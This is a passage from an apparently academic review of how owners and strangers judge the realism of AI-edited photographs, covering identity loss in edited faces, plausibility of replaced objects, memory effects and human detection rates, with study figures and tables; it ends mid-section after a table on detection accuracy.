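An edited face can have none of the errors in the catalogue and still be wrong because it no longer looks like the same person. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* found in 2025 that this was a major weakness of AI editors. The study used requests from PhotoshopRequest, an online forum where people ask volunteers and paid freelancers to edit their photographs. For 328 of the requests, raters compared an AI edit with a human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fulfilled the request. They preferred the human edit in 66.0 per cent of votes and the AI edit in 25.8 per cent. The gap was widest for requests with a predictable result, such as erasing an object, and narrower for open-ended requests.

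AI edits lost most often because the editor had misunderstood the request, but the researchers also found that edits frequently distorted people's identity. In one demonstration, they told GPT-4o to change the colour of a person's shirt, then repeatedly fed the result back and asked for another colour. After several rounds, the face was no longer recognisably the same. Editors also smoothed skin and polished faces without being asked. Software that predicts how attractive people will find a picture gave the AI edits an average score of 5.56 and the original photographs 5.32. An edit can therefore make a face look better by general standards but less like the person.

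Whether an error is visible therefore depends on what the viewer has seen or knows. Someone who has only the edited picture can notice a sixth finger, but would need the original photograph or some knowledge of the person to notice that the edit narrowed the nose. Wu and colleagues' participants had both. An editor could therefore produce portraits that look right to strangers but wrong to the people in them.

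### Whether the errors are disappearing

Measurements from 2026 show that current AI editors still change faces. Most of these measurements use face-recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The similarity score is higher for better likenesses, but it is only a rough guide to what a friend or relative would notice.

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors on celebrity portraits and evaluated about a million images. One of the six was FLUX.1 Kontext Pro, the editor in Wu and colleagues' study. The researchers edited each portrait four times in a row and compared every result with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most editors, the similarity score over the four edits averaged 22 to 33 per cent below its starting value. Kontext Pro did best on one of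 the two collections of portraits, with an average loss of 28.7 per cent. On that collection, its loss was 24.6 per cent for changes to hair and 37.5 per cent for changes to the direction of the head or gaze.

This partly supports the visible-error view, which requires larger errors when the edit concerns the face itself. But some of the difference would appear without any error, because a genuine photograph of someone looking away also tends to match their other pictures less well. Nair and colleagues left out facial expressions, which they considered too subtle to evaluate reliably, so their results do not cover the new smiles that owners often want. They did count unrequested changes, and Kontext Pro made about 18 per 100 instructions on the same portraits. A common one was straightening a person's hair when the instruction was only to give them a bob.

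Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, tested newer editors on photographs of about 300 people. They work for Phota Labs, which sells a tool for preserving identity, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary editors preserve it badly. Similarity fell from about 0.71 at the start of a series of edits to 0.53 after four with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and from 0.65 to 0.50 with Google's Nano Banana 2. The scores compare each face with an average of the person's other photographs, so even an unedited picture would score below 1. The decline is therefore more informative than the level, and it agrees with what Nair and colleagues found using other editors, faces and recognition software.

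Small faces changed the most. For GPT-Image-2, similarity was about 0.71 when the face was large but 0.56 when it took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, as it often would in a scenic holiday photograph. Ren and colleagues also found that an editor could produce an attractive picture and follow the instruction well while losing the likeness, so better general picture quality does not guarantee that edited people will look like themselves.

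*Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026), the most recent study, tested editors available in November 2026, including GPT Image 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3, on previews of cosmetic surgery to the jaw or nose of 15 synthetic faces. The instructions ruled out skin smoothing, wrinkle removal and any change of identity. Even so, the typical colour change in the part of the upper face that should have stayed the same was 3.1 on a standard scale, nearly half the 6.6 in the region meant to change. In the published examples, an edit to the jaw also smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes.

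FLUX 3, from the company that made Wu and colleagues' editor, was an exception. It mostly returned the photograph unchanged when asked to alter the jaw, but it altered noses about as much as the other editors did while leaving the eyes and forehead almost untouched. This hints that unrequested damage can be reduced. Ilyosbekov's test used few faces, one attempt at each edit and no human raters, so it can't show whether people would notice the improvement.

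The scores from these tests cannot be compared to show a trend, because each test used different faces, edits and points of comparison. They show that the proposed cause is still present in leading editors. Whether the gap will shrink as predicted is therefore still unresolved, and testing this would require owners to rate the same kinds of edit made with an older and a newer tool. If newer tools corrected odd teeth and waxy skin but still made the face look like someone else's, strangers might see a great improvement while owners saw very little.

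Some owners may also remain dissatisfied with a better-rendered edit because they object to the kind of change. Wu and colleagues report that participants changed environments readily but found an edit unacceptable if it affected a person's identity. An owner who disapproves of a new face may also rate it as less real. Researchers could separate disapproval from visible errors by choosing face edits and background edits that strangers detect equally often, and asking owners to rate them. If the owners still gave the faces lower scores, errors that anyone can see would not explain the difference.

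## The view that viewers respond to whether the edit makes sense

On this view, people judge an edited picture mainly by its plausibility, meaning how well its content fits the rest of the scene and what they know of the world. If an editor adds a sailing boat to the water behind a family on the seafront, viewers have no reason to doubt it, but they would suspect a grand piano floating in the same spot, however well it was rendered.

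One argument for this view is that viewers have little else to go on. People are bad at noticing changes even when they see both versions of a scene, a difficulty known as change blindness. In a 1997 experiment, Rensink and colleagues alternated two photographs that differed in one region, and viewers often struggled to find the difference. Someone looking at an edited photograph has a harder task because they can't compare it with the original. If software has replaced a dog with a well-drawn cat, the picture contains no sign of the swap, whereas a toaster in the dog's place would at least give the viewer something to question.

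Giakoumoglou and colleagues' results fit this account but do not separate odd content from poor rendering. Deng designed an experiment to do so.

### Varying plausibility and size separately

The 59 participants saw 60 scenes online, each in one of five versions. One version was the untouched photograph. In the other four, AI had replaced an object with something plausible or implausible, and the edit was either small (meant to cover 5 to 10 per cent of the picture) or large (25 to 40 per cent). The versions rotated across participants, so nobody saw the same scene twice. The following edits to one scene involved a dog and a bed.

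| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Small (9.7% of the picture) | Dog becomes a cat | Dog becomes a toaster |
| Large (33.8% of the picture) | Bed becomes a leather ottoman | Bed becomes a surfboard |

A language model planned each replacement, and an inpainting model, FLUX.1 Fill, made it. The software then restored the original pixels outside the edited region, which removed the stray damage that had helped participants in Nebioglu and colleagues' study.

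Deng also tried to render all four kinds of edit equally well, since viewers might otherwise catch the toaster only because the software had drawn it badly. GPT-4o first looked for the altered region without being told what the edit was. It then compared its answer with the planned edit and scored the picture for visible flaws and coherence. Deng regenerated any picture that failed any of five criteria.

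Participants judged whether AI had modified each picture while software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The next table gives the main results for the edited pictures. Positive numbers mean the outcome was higher for implausible edits or for large ones.

| Outcome | Implausible compared with plausible | Large compared with small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, corrected for the size of the edit | +0.160 (p = 0.41) | −1.956 (p < 0.001) |
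| Correct judgement | +0.774 (p < 0.001) | +0.259 (p = 0.011) |
| Looked at the edit but missed it | −0.611 (p < 0.001) | +0.229 (p = 0.026) |

Deng ran twelve tests and therefore lowered the significance threshold to about 0.004. Only the three results with p below 0.001 passed. Deng concludes that detection has two stages, with an edit's size determining whether it captures attention and its plausibility determining whether the viewer then recognises it as fake.

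The coefficient of 0.774 is a difference in log-odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds of catching an edit were about 2.2 times (e^0.774) as high when it was implausible. Participants were right on about half of the edited pictures (841 of 1,704, going by the correct answers counted in Deng's response-time analysis). Around that average, the coefficient corresponds to catching roughly 40 per cent of plausible edits and 59 per cent of implausible ones.

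That substantial difference supports the view. But people who were looking for AI changes still missed about four in ten of the edits that Deng designed to be implausible. Real rooms contain odd things, so a viewer may reasonably decide that somebody put a toaster on the bed. These figures are also hit rates, so some of the successes with plausible edits may have been lucky guesses.

### Looking without seeing

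Psychologists say that a person has "looked but failed to see" when their eyes rest on something but they don't report it. Deng cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into a scan, although many had looked straight at it. In Deng's own experiment, viewers made this error when they looked at the edited region and still judged the picture unedited.

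Participants often looked at the edit and still missed it. They looked at it in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials, or 81 per cent. Even if they missed every edit they never looked at, more than 60 per cent of misses must have come after they had looked. The odds of this error were about 46 per cent lower when the edit was implausible.

The term fits some of these misses better than others. A viewer who looks at a toaster on a bed and reports nothing odd resembles the radiologists. But if the edit replaced a dog with a cat, a viewer who finds the cat ordinary has still seen it, and has no evidence that the dog was ever there. Missing a well-rendered, plausible edit after looking at it is therefore not necessarily a failure of perception.

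The results for attention need more care, because they seem to point in two directions. Participants spent 15.5 per cent of their viewing time on small edits and 59.5 per cent on large ones. A gaze wandering at random would also land on a large region more often, so Deng corrected for chance:

attention index = share of viewing time spent on the edit ÷ share of the picture the edit covers.

Random looking would produce a value of 1. A small edit in the middle of its intended size range covers 7.5 per cent of the picture and would score 0.155 ÷ 0.075, or about 2.1. A large edit in the middle of its range covers 32.5 per cent and would score 0.595 ÷ 0.325, or about 1.8. Large edits get more attention in total but less relative to their size, which is why the coefficient for size is negative.

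The index is also biased toward higher scores for small edits. Even if a viewer looks only at the edit, one that covers a third of the picture cannot score above 3, while one that covers a twentieth can reach 20. The reported gap of 1.956 is larger than the average viewing times allow for edits within the planned size ranges, so some small edits may have been smaller than intended and received very high scores. The data do support the simpler conclusion that viewers are more likely to look at a large edit because it takes up more of the picture, and that they can overlook a small one completely. In one example, a viewer's gaze circled an unedited pizza and never reached an altered clock in the lower corner.

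Deng found no clear effect of plausibility on attention, but a more precise experiment found one. In *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2022) used a laboratory eye tracker while 20 people looked freely at photographs of 36 indoor scenes. Each scene had two versions that differed in one real object, such as a hairbrush or a shoe on a bathroom sink. People looked at the out-of-place objects more and reached them sooner, after their gaze had paused an average of 5.0 times, compared with 6.0 for ordinary objects.

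Other laboratory results are mixed. *The Changing Landscape*, a review of research on eye movements, describes one experiment in which a computer printer on a kitchen stove did not attract people's first glances, and another in which people did tend to look at odd objects. The task may matter, since Deng's participants were searching for edits and Pedziwiatr and colleagues' were not. Plausibility may well affect both of Deng's stages, but its effect on the first may have been too small for webcams to detect.

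### How far the experiment can be trusted

Webcam tracking is accurate to only 1 to 1.4 degrees of visual angle, by the estimate Deng cites, and about an eighth of the recorded gaze points fell outside the picture. The software must sometimes have recorded viewers as looking at a small edit when they were looking beside it. This weakens the results about viewers who looked at an edit without noticing it, but not the finding that people caught implausible edits more often, which does not depend on gaze data.

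Deng's main model for that finding accounted for differences between participants but not for some scenes being easier than others, so it treated several people's judgements of the same toaster as independent evidence. Adding a term for each scene changed the estimates only slightly. Neither version let the effect of plausibility vary between scenes or between people, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

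Plausibility and size together also explained just under a quarter of the variation between pictures in how often viewers missed the edit. When Deng used the two to predict the miss rate for each picture, the predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.48. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because each edited version received only about seven judgements on average.

Odd edits may differ from ordinary ones in more than their meaning. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the same object in a photograph twice, once plausibly and once oddly, such as with an ordinary ceramic mug and a mug made of liquid. They tested nine programs that mark where a picture has changed. Averaged over four AI editors, the programs marked the plausible edits less accurately in 26 of 27 comparisons. The gap remained in 25 of 27 when the researchers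 kept only pairs whose two edits changed the pixels by nearly the same amount.

Zhuang and colleagues infer that the programs rely partly on odd content. Alternatively, an editor may leave a greater number of faint traces when it draws something unusual, such as a mug made of liquid, because its training data contain few examples. Zhuang and colleagues accept that their design cannot rule out every such trace, and Deng's participants might have noticed some too.

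One result favours the explanation based on meaning. Three experts examined 500 of the pairs and found the intended oddity in 372, or 74.4 per cent. In those pairs, all nine programs did better on the odd edit. In the other 128, the editor had received an odd instruction but produced nothing visibly odd, and six of the nine programs did worse on the edit made from that instruction. An odd instruction alone therefore gave most programs no advantage.

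The same figures are a reason for caution about any experiment that labels edits by what the researcher requested. Deng's quality check compared each picture with its plan, which should have caught many failures, but an AI model did the checking. If some of the edits labelled implausible looked ordinary to people, the real effect of plausibility is larger than Deng measured.

A direct test would use genuine photographs of odd scenes. If viewers respond to plausibility, they should mistake a photograph of a shoe on a sink for an AI edit more often than one of a hairbrush on a sink. Pedziwiatr and colleagues' photographs would suit this test well because they contain no AI rendering that could also make viewers suspicious.

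### Why meaning is easier to check than geometry

Viewers also often miss physical inconsistencies, such as a shadow that points towards the sun or a reflection in the wrong place, which suggests that they don't check everything in a picture for consistency. In 2010, Farid and Bravo showed people computer-generated scenes made of simple geometric shapes, some of which had inconsistent shadows, reflections or perspective. According to *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, observers identified nearly all the tampering when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of a room. That later paper tested viewers on real photographs, where clutter can hide distortions, and found that their ability was limited there too.

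To check the shadows in the seafront photograph properly, a viewer would have to draw a line from the tip of each shadow through the top of the object that cast it. If the sun is the only light, all these lines must meet at one point, which may lie far outside the frame. Checking reflections requires a similar construction. Few people know the method, and blurred or overlapping shadows make it hard to apply by eye.

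Viewers need little effort to understand what a scene shows. According to *The interplay between gaze and consistency in scene viewing*, people grasp the gist of a scene, such as that it is a kitchen, within about a tenth of a second. They then expect certain objects and a certain layout. For example, a viewer who recognises a bedroom would not expect a toaster there.

People may also have good reason to pay little attention to shadows. Ehinger, Allen and Wolfe (2016), in *Change blindness for cast shadows in natural scenes*, point out that a shadow changes or disappears with the light, while the object that casts it stays the same. So ignoring shadows helps people recognise objects under different lighting. Rensink and Cavanagh (2004), in *The Influence of Cast Shadows on Visual Search*, found signs that this happens early in vision. People were worse at searching for a region of a particular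 shape when it looked like a shadow cast by light from above. The visual system apparently identifies such regions quickly and then discounts them, which makes their shapes harder to use.

People don't always neglect shadows, and can evidently use them when a task gives them enough reason to. In *Change blindness for cast shadows in natural scenes*, people had to find differences between alternating pictures. *Visual attention in change blindness for objects and shadows* later repeated the comparison with a better balance of shadow and object changes, and found that people detected shadow changes better than object changes, even though they looked at the objects more often.

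Viewers seem to check physical consistency when the picture allows an easy comparison, but they mostly tolerate errors that would take geometry to detect. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) asked 105 people to rate computer-generated scenes from 1 ("very unnatural") to 5 ("natural"). In some scenes, Fukiage had mirrored the floor so that the shadows changed while the objects stayed in place. Raters objected to the wrong shadow of a teapot, whose spout and handle can be compared with the shadow's outline, but tolerated wrong shadows from shapes without such landmarks. They also objected strongly to small errors in the colour of a reflection.

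### Extended backgrounds, removed bystanders and changed faces

This view predicts high realness for extensions. Viewers would expect more promenade and sky beyond the edge of a seafront photograph, and they probably wouldn't notice slightly inconsistent shadows in the new part. The prediction would fail only if the editor added something foreign to the place, such as palm trees beside a Scottish harbour.

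Removals should do equally well, because an empty stretch of pavement rarely conflicts with anything in the scene. The exceptions are removals that leave something unexplained, like a hand on a shoulder or a dog lead that nobody is holding. A leftover shadow may matter less than expected. The owners in Wu and colleagues' study gave extensions and removals the highest ratings, as this view predicts. But Deng and Zhuang and colleagues tested only replacements, so applying their results to extensions and removals is an extrapolation.

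Faces are harder for the view to explain, although viewers do notice when the parts of a face do not fit together. Fukiage also had 143 people rate photographs of faces whose eyes and mouth software had flipped in place. The change lowered naturalness by 2.73 standard deviations when the face was upright, but by only 1.09 when the whole picture was upside down. The altered pixels were the same both times, so the difference must come from how well viewers could read the face. The view can therefore explain why people reject a smile that does not match the eyes, or a broad grin at a funeral.

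Owners gave changes to faces the lowest realness ratings of all, although most smiles they request have neither problem. A girl smiling on a family holiday is plausible, so a well-rendered smile should look as real as a cat on a bed. Plausibility in Deng's sense, where an object either belongs in a kind of scene or does not, does not explain these low ratings.

A defender of this view could widen plausibility to include what a viewer knows about the particular people in the picture. This has some justification, because plausibility always depends on knowledge. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* lists historical inaccuracies and public figures in unlikely settings among its sociocultural errors, and only an informed viewer can notice these. Similarly, a smile that shows teeth may be implausible for a girl who never smiles that way. Her father would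 know this but a stranger would not, so the wider view predicts that they will disagree about the same well-made picture.

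## The view that viewers compare the edit with what they remember

The father in the seafront example could reject his daughter's new smile because he knows how she smiles. More generally, Wu and colleagues propose that owners judge an edited photograph against their "felt memory", meaning the event as they experienced it and now recall it. A picture that fits this memory can look real to its owner even if the camera recorded something else. Owners are strictest about faces, which Wu and colleagues call anchors because they establish who the photograph is about.

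All twelve participants said they cared more about their mental impression of an event than about accuracy. One remembered a day as unbearably hot, but her photograph looked overcast, so she added sunshine. Another added sunlight to a cloudy scene and rated the result as more real than the original. Visible errors and implausible content can't easily explain that rating, since the original had no AI errors and a cloudy day is plausible. But if owners judge a photograph against their memory, an edit can bring it closer to what they remember.

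The same reasoning could explain why one participant gave 4 out of 5 to a picture with misspelled balloons. She had asked the editor to tidy the "Happy Birthday" balloons behind her, and it garbled a word and altered other background details. She explained that some letters had fallen off before the photograph was taken, but the balloons had looked neat when she first opened the door. The edit therefore matched an earlier moment. She was evidently comparing it with her memory of the scene's general look, because she can't have remembered the misspelling.

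Participants compared faces much more closely. One said that an altered face was like "looking at another person". Three Asian participants were uncomfortable when the editor gave them broad smiles with white teeth, a style that Wu and colleagues associate with Western portraits. "It doesn't feel like my own smile," one said. A smile could be well rendered and suit the occasion but still be wrong for that person. Another participant had the editor take his hand out of his pocket. He found the result convincing at a glance, but when he looked closely, the hands seemed different from his own.

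According to Wu and colleagues, the two participants who liked their altered smiles had received ones that closely matched their real expressions. One of them called the smile in her ten-year-old photograph very good but said that her edited five-year-old photograph "doesn't look like me". Her opposite verdicts make sense if she was judging whether each face looked like her, but a general objection to altering faces can't explain them.

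Owners also objected to some changes to the surroundings. The participant whose edit removed a pier along with a crowd briefly wondered which of two places the photograph showed. Another asked for an open car door and got a car with the steering wheel on the left, which is wrong for Australia. How precisely an owner remembers something may therefore matter more than whether it is a person or part of the background. Only a narrow range of faces would pass for an owner's daughter, but many skies would fit their memory of a beach because few people remember the exact clouds.

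### How far the interviews support the explanation

Two of the four guiding questions, on state of mind and on the content of the memory, encouraged participants to think about what they remembered, which partly explains why they emphasized memory in the interviews. Wu and colleagues classified the reason for each of the 133 requests and assigned only 10 to "memory alignment", though they also interpret the more common wish to strengthen a mood as serving felt memory.

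Participants may also have used "real" in a different sense. The woman who added sunshine to her overcast photograph said "I'm happy even though it's not real", which became the paper's title. An owner can therefore welcome an edit and still regard it as unreal. Felt memory may often explain why owners like an edit without explaining how real they think it looks. The ratings for removals support this, because these edits looked real to owners but did not strengthen their emotional connection to the memory, which a closer match to felt memory presumably would.

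Some edits added things that were not part of the remembered event. One participant added a dark root with a white flower to a photograph from a trip that had helped her recover from a difficult period. She was surprised at how realistic it looked and said it made her fragmented memories more concrete. The root matched only what the trip later meant to her. If felt memory includes such later meanings, it is hard to name an edit that would fail to match it, and the explanation can no longer be tested.

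In the Sydney study, participants explained their edits after rating them, so someone who liked a picture may have decided afterwards that it matched the memory. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking owners to describe the weather, the expressions and the setting before they saw any edits. Strangers could then judge how closely each edited picture matched the description, and the researchers could check whether owners rated the closer matches as more real.

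Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the editor changed faces inconsistently and unpredictably. The person who felt they were looking at somebody else may have correctly noticed a poor likeness. This is consistent with the memory explanation, because the owner needed to know the face to notice the difference. But the low ratings for faces therefore do not show that owners would reject an edit that preserved the likeness.

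### Small changes to familiar faces

Familiarity could make a small change obvious to a photograph's owner even when a stranger would not notice it. Suppose an editor moves a girl's mouth slightly lower. A stranger can compare her face only with faces in general, which vary widely enough that the new position looks normal. Her father can compare it with her own face, in which the mouth's position varies much less, so it may now be lower than he has ever seen it.

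Ramon (2015), in *Perception of global facial geometry is modulated through experience*, tested this kind of sensitivity with photographs of psychology students. Twelve of their classmates and twelve strangers saw a face for half a second, saw it again after a short gap, and said whether the two images were identical. Software had altered some of the images by moving the eyes closer together or further apart and the mouth up or down. Each feature moved about five pixels on a face roughly 200 pixels wide, equivalent to a few millimetres on a real face.

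Classmates told original faces from altered ones more often than chance, but strangers did not. The difference between the groups was very large, at about 1.4 standard deviations, calculated from Ramon's test statistic. Strangers did as well as classmates when the two pictures were identical or both altered, so they were probably not just paying less attention. Ramon suggests that seeing a person at many distances teaches viewers the overall layout of the face. But the groups were small, and the software moved features without changing the expression, so the result may not apply fully to a generated smile.

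Diel and Lewis (2022), in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, measured how people react to altered faces. They showed the same ten celebrity faces to 33 British and 33 German participants. Five of the celebrities were well known in Britain but largely unknown in Germany, and for the other five the reverse was true. The researchers moved the eyes apart and the mouth down in four steps, and participants rated how eerie, creepy, strange, repulsive and humanlike each version looked.

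As the distortion grew, familiar faces became uncanny and lost human likeness faster than unfamiliar ones. Upright familiar faces looked less uncanny than upright unfamiliar ones before any distortion and more uncanny at the strongest distortion, with no significant difference at the levels in between. In a separate matching task, people were not significantly better at telling apart versions of an upright familiar face than versions of an upright unfamiliar one. The evidence that familiarity made the distortions more disturbing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them easier to see.

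Viewers may not need to know a face to notice gross errors in it. *Is the Thatcher Illusion Modulated by Face Familiarity?* used faces with flipped eyes and mouths, as Fukiage did. Overall sensitivity was slightly higher for famous faces (d′ = 2.74) than for others (d′ = 2.57), but the advantage was significant only when the whole face was upside down. Familiarity should therefore matter most for edits that leave a face looking normal but slightly unlike its owner.

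The main evidence against a large advantage for viewers who are familiar with the person pictured comes from a study of AI-generated pictures of celebrities. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make a new picture of each of 100 celebrities from a real photograph. In one experiment, 115 people saw a mixture of real and generated pictures and were told each celebrity's name. They judged whether each picture was a real photo or computer-generated, then rated how familiar they were with the person's appearance.

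| Familiarity with the celebrity | Generated pictures recognised | Real photographs recognised | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 34% | 59% | −0.18 |
| Highest | 29% | 79% | 0.25 |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. People who knew a face well were more willing to call any picture of it real, which helped them judge photographs correctly but not fakes. Their sensitivity rose only from slightly below zero to slightly above it. Kramer and colleagues suggest that familiarity may make viewers more tolerant of variation, because they have seen the person look different in many pictures.

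Another experiment with celebrity faces, described in UC Riverside's *Celebrity and fans* (2023), tested 52 students' memory of faces that blended a celebrity with somebody else. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Celebrity Sightings Have a Built-in Contradiction*, familiarity made the students' memory of these faces more precise but also biased it towards the celebrity's real face. The owner of a photograph might similarly overlook an edited face that is slightly wrong because it brings the right person to mind.

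Celebrities may be unusually easy for AI to depict, since its training data probably include many more photographs of them than of most families. Kramer and colleagues also tested completely new pictures rather than pictures with one feature changed, and their participants knew the celebrities mainly through the media. The results may therefore underestimate how much a parent would notice in an edited picture of their child.

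Kramer and colleagues' next experiment raises a different possibility, that owners notice changes mainly because they can compare the edit with the original. The researchers placed each picture between two other photographs of the same celebrity, both labelled as real. The 127 participants recognised 56 per cent of the generated pictures as generated, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier experiment, and d′ rose from 0.10 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues' participants saw the original itself, which is an even better reference. Some of their apparent sensitivity to faces may therefore have come from comparing the edit with the original on the screen, which a stranger could also do.

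### How edited pictures can change the memory

An owner's memory is also an unstable standard, because looking at an edited picture can change it. In *Adaptation effects of highly familiar faces* (2007), people first looked at altered versions of faces they knew from television or films. When they then picked the true face from a series of gradually altered ones, their choices shifted towards the version they had just seen. An owner who tries several edits of the same face may therefore become less certain what the original looked like.

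*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI edits affect memory of a whole scene. The study divided 200 people in the United States into four groups. Everyone saw 24 original pictures in two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. The first group then saw the originals again, and the second saw a set in which AI had edited 12 of the 24 pictures. The third saw short AI-generated videos made from the originals, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited set.

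Participants then answered a question about each original, such as whether the bride had been smiling, while looking at a copy with the relevant detail covered. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory, so the figures include guesses and ordinary forgetting. The control group saw the originals twice, and its error rate is the baseline for mistakes made without any edit. The next table gives the percentage of questions answered wrongly, with the ratio to the control group in brackets.

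| Edited content | Originals again | AI-edited images | Videos of edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 41.8% (2.2) | 45.3% (2.4) |
| Objects | 15.6% | 20.9% (1.3) | 36.7% (2.3) |
| Environment | 9.5% | 24.8% (2.6) | 33.3% (3.5) |
| All edited pictures | 18.9% | 31.4% (1.7) | 38.7% (2.0) |

The ratios here are recalculated from the paper's percentages, which give 3.5 for videos of edited environments, not the 2.2 the paper reports. The paper describes environments as the most vulnerable to distortion because their error rate rose by the largest multiple. That multiple is large partly because the control group made so few mistakes about environments. In percentage points, edited images of people raised the error rate most, by 23 points, compared with 15 for environments and 5 for objects.

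These comparisons rest on very few pictures, apparently three per category. The percentages are consistent with that number, and the paper lists three examples for each category. The edits to people changed a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and the gender of someone in a group. Different pictures could easily have changed the order, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues present this part of their analysis as exploratory.

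The experiment shows that viewers can misremember edits to people as part of the original photograph at least as readily as edits to surroundings. It did not measure how real the pictures looked, and someone could find an edited face odd yet still misremember the original. Participants had glimpsed the people in the pictures only once, so they had little to compare the edits with. Their results are the reverse of the owners' ratings, as one would expect if resistance to an altered face depends on knowing that face.

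Eight of Wu and colleagues' participants worried that convincing edits might change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip and asked the editor to put her own hat back on her in the photo. She said the result looked so real that she might forget the swap in a few years. If she did, an edit that now conflicts with her memory could come to match it, and she should then rate it as more real. Researchers could test this by asking owners to rate the same edits again after several months, during which some owners would see the edited versions and others only the originals.

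### Viewers who do not share the memory

The explanation combines felt memory of an event with the knowledge of a person needed to recognise a loss of likeness, and a viewer can have one without the other. The girl's aunt, who stayed at home, knows her niece's smile but not the weather on the seafront, while a passer-by that day may remember the grey sky but would not recognise the girl. Comparing the ratings of owners, absent relatives and strangers would help separate the two. If the aunt objected to the new smile as strongly as the father did, knowledge of the girl's face would be enough to explain his reaction.

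The view could also be tested using the photographs' ages. Memories of an event usually fade over ten years, so owners should be less strict about its details in older photographs. They may remain strict about the face of someone they still see every day, although a child's face from ten years ago is harder to recall exactly. Wu and colleagues report how the requests varied with the age of the photograph, but not how the realness ratings did. Their existing ratings could be used to check this, though with only twelve people the answer would be rough.

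This view predicts almost nothing about how strangers judge an edit, because they remember neither the event nor the people. They have no reason to prefer the sunny version of an overcast day, and they cannot know that a smile belongs to somebody else. Unless they can compare the edit with the original, they can judge it only by visible errors and implausible content. If strangers also rate altered people as less real than altered surroundings, something other than memory must cause that judgement.

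## Whether strangers also find altered people less real

Many experiments have asked strangers to pick out AI pictures, but most of those pictures came entirely from an image generator rather than from altering a photograph. The results conflict over whether pictures of people are easier or harder to recognise as fake than pictures of landscapes.

### Edited people and generated people

If the father on the seafront gives his daughter a new smile, he has edited a person. Most of the picture still records a real afternoon, and the face belongs to a real girl, though it may no longer look like her. If he adds a sailing boat instead, the inpainted picture still contains people, but he didn't ask for them to be changed. A model can also generate a whole picture of a smiling girl from a written description, in which case the girl isn't a real person.

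These differences affect what a viewer can notice. Nebioglu and colleagues' participants often recognised a background edit in a celebrity portrait because the software had slightly damaged the face. Viewers may therefore be right that a portrait was edited even when the edit was not aimed at the person. In a wholly generated portrait, the skin, clothes and background may all share one artificial look. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also separates manipulating a real face from synthesising a new one, and its catalogue of visible errors covers only synthesised faces.

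### Microsoft's "Real or Not" game

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online game that Microsoft built to show the public how hard AI pictures are to recognise. Each game showed 15 pictures, one at a time, drawn at random from about 350 real photographs and 700 AI pictures. Between 1 and 8 August 2024, about 12,500 people around the world made roughly 287,000 judgements, of which 62 per cent were correct. Players did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

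About two thirds of the pictures were AI-made, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored 68 per cent, more than the 62 per cent that the researchers describe as only slightly better than flipping a coin. The published counts give a clearer measure. Players recognised 63 per cent of the AI pictures and called about 40 per cent of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of a little under 0.6. They could tell the two apart to some extent, though less well than Nebioglu and colleagues' participants could tell ordinary inpaintings from untouched photographs.

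Roca and colleagues suggest that players did best on people because humans are experts at recognising faces, so anything abnormal in a face stands out in a way that an equally large error in a hillside does not.

Other results from the game complicate this explanation. Players recognised fewer than half of the faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator trained against a second network that detects its fakes. Roca and colleagues point out that these faces resemble amateur snapshots because the networks were trained on them. Newer generators such as Midjourney tend to produce a studio-like finish, which the public may have learned to recognise. If so, players may have caught many of the generated people by their glossy style rather than by flaws in their faces.

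Players also recognised fewer than half of the inpaintings, the only edited photographs that the paper describes in the game. Software picked a region or object at random, a model described it, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL replaced it with something of the same description. A bench would become another bench, so most of these edits should have been plausible. Roca and colleagues give no separate result for inpainted people, which would bear directly on altered faces. Players also called about 40 per cent of the real photographs AI, and that is the rate to compare with, so a hit rate below half does not mean that they noticed nothing.

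The ranking of subjects is also uncertain because nobody checked that the AI pictures of people and landscapes were equally well made. Roca and colleagues similarly warn against using their results to rank the generators, because they tried to include both easy and difficult pictures from each one, but not in equal proportions.

### Opposite results for faces

Roca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that agrees with theirs. In *Seeing is not always believing* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 50 people each judged whether 100 pictures were real or AI-generated, with no time limit. The AI pictures came from Midjourney V5, and annotators had removed any that looked fake at first glance. Viewers were more accurate on pictures of people than on pictures of landscapes or objects. How often they mistook real photographs for AI can also be calculated from the published figures.

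| Subject | Accuracy | AI pictures recognised | Real photographs called AI (calculated) | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people | 67.5% | 59.7% | 24.7% | 0.93 |
| Women | 66.4% | 62.8% | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| Men | 64.3% | 57.3% | 28.7% | 0.75 |
| Landscapes | 56.5% | 57.1% | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Objects | 50.8% | 38.0% | 36.3% | 0.04 |

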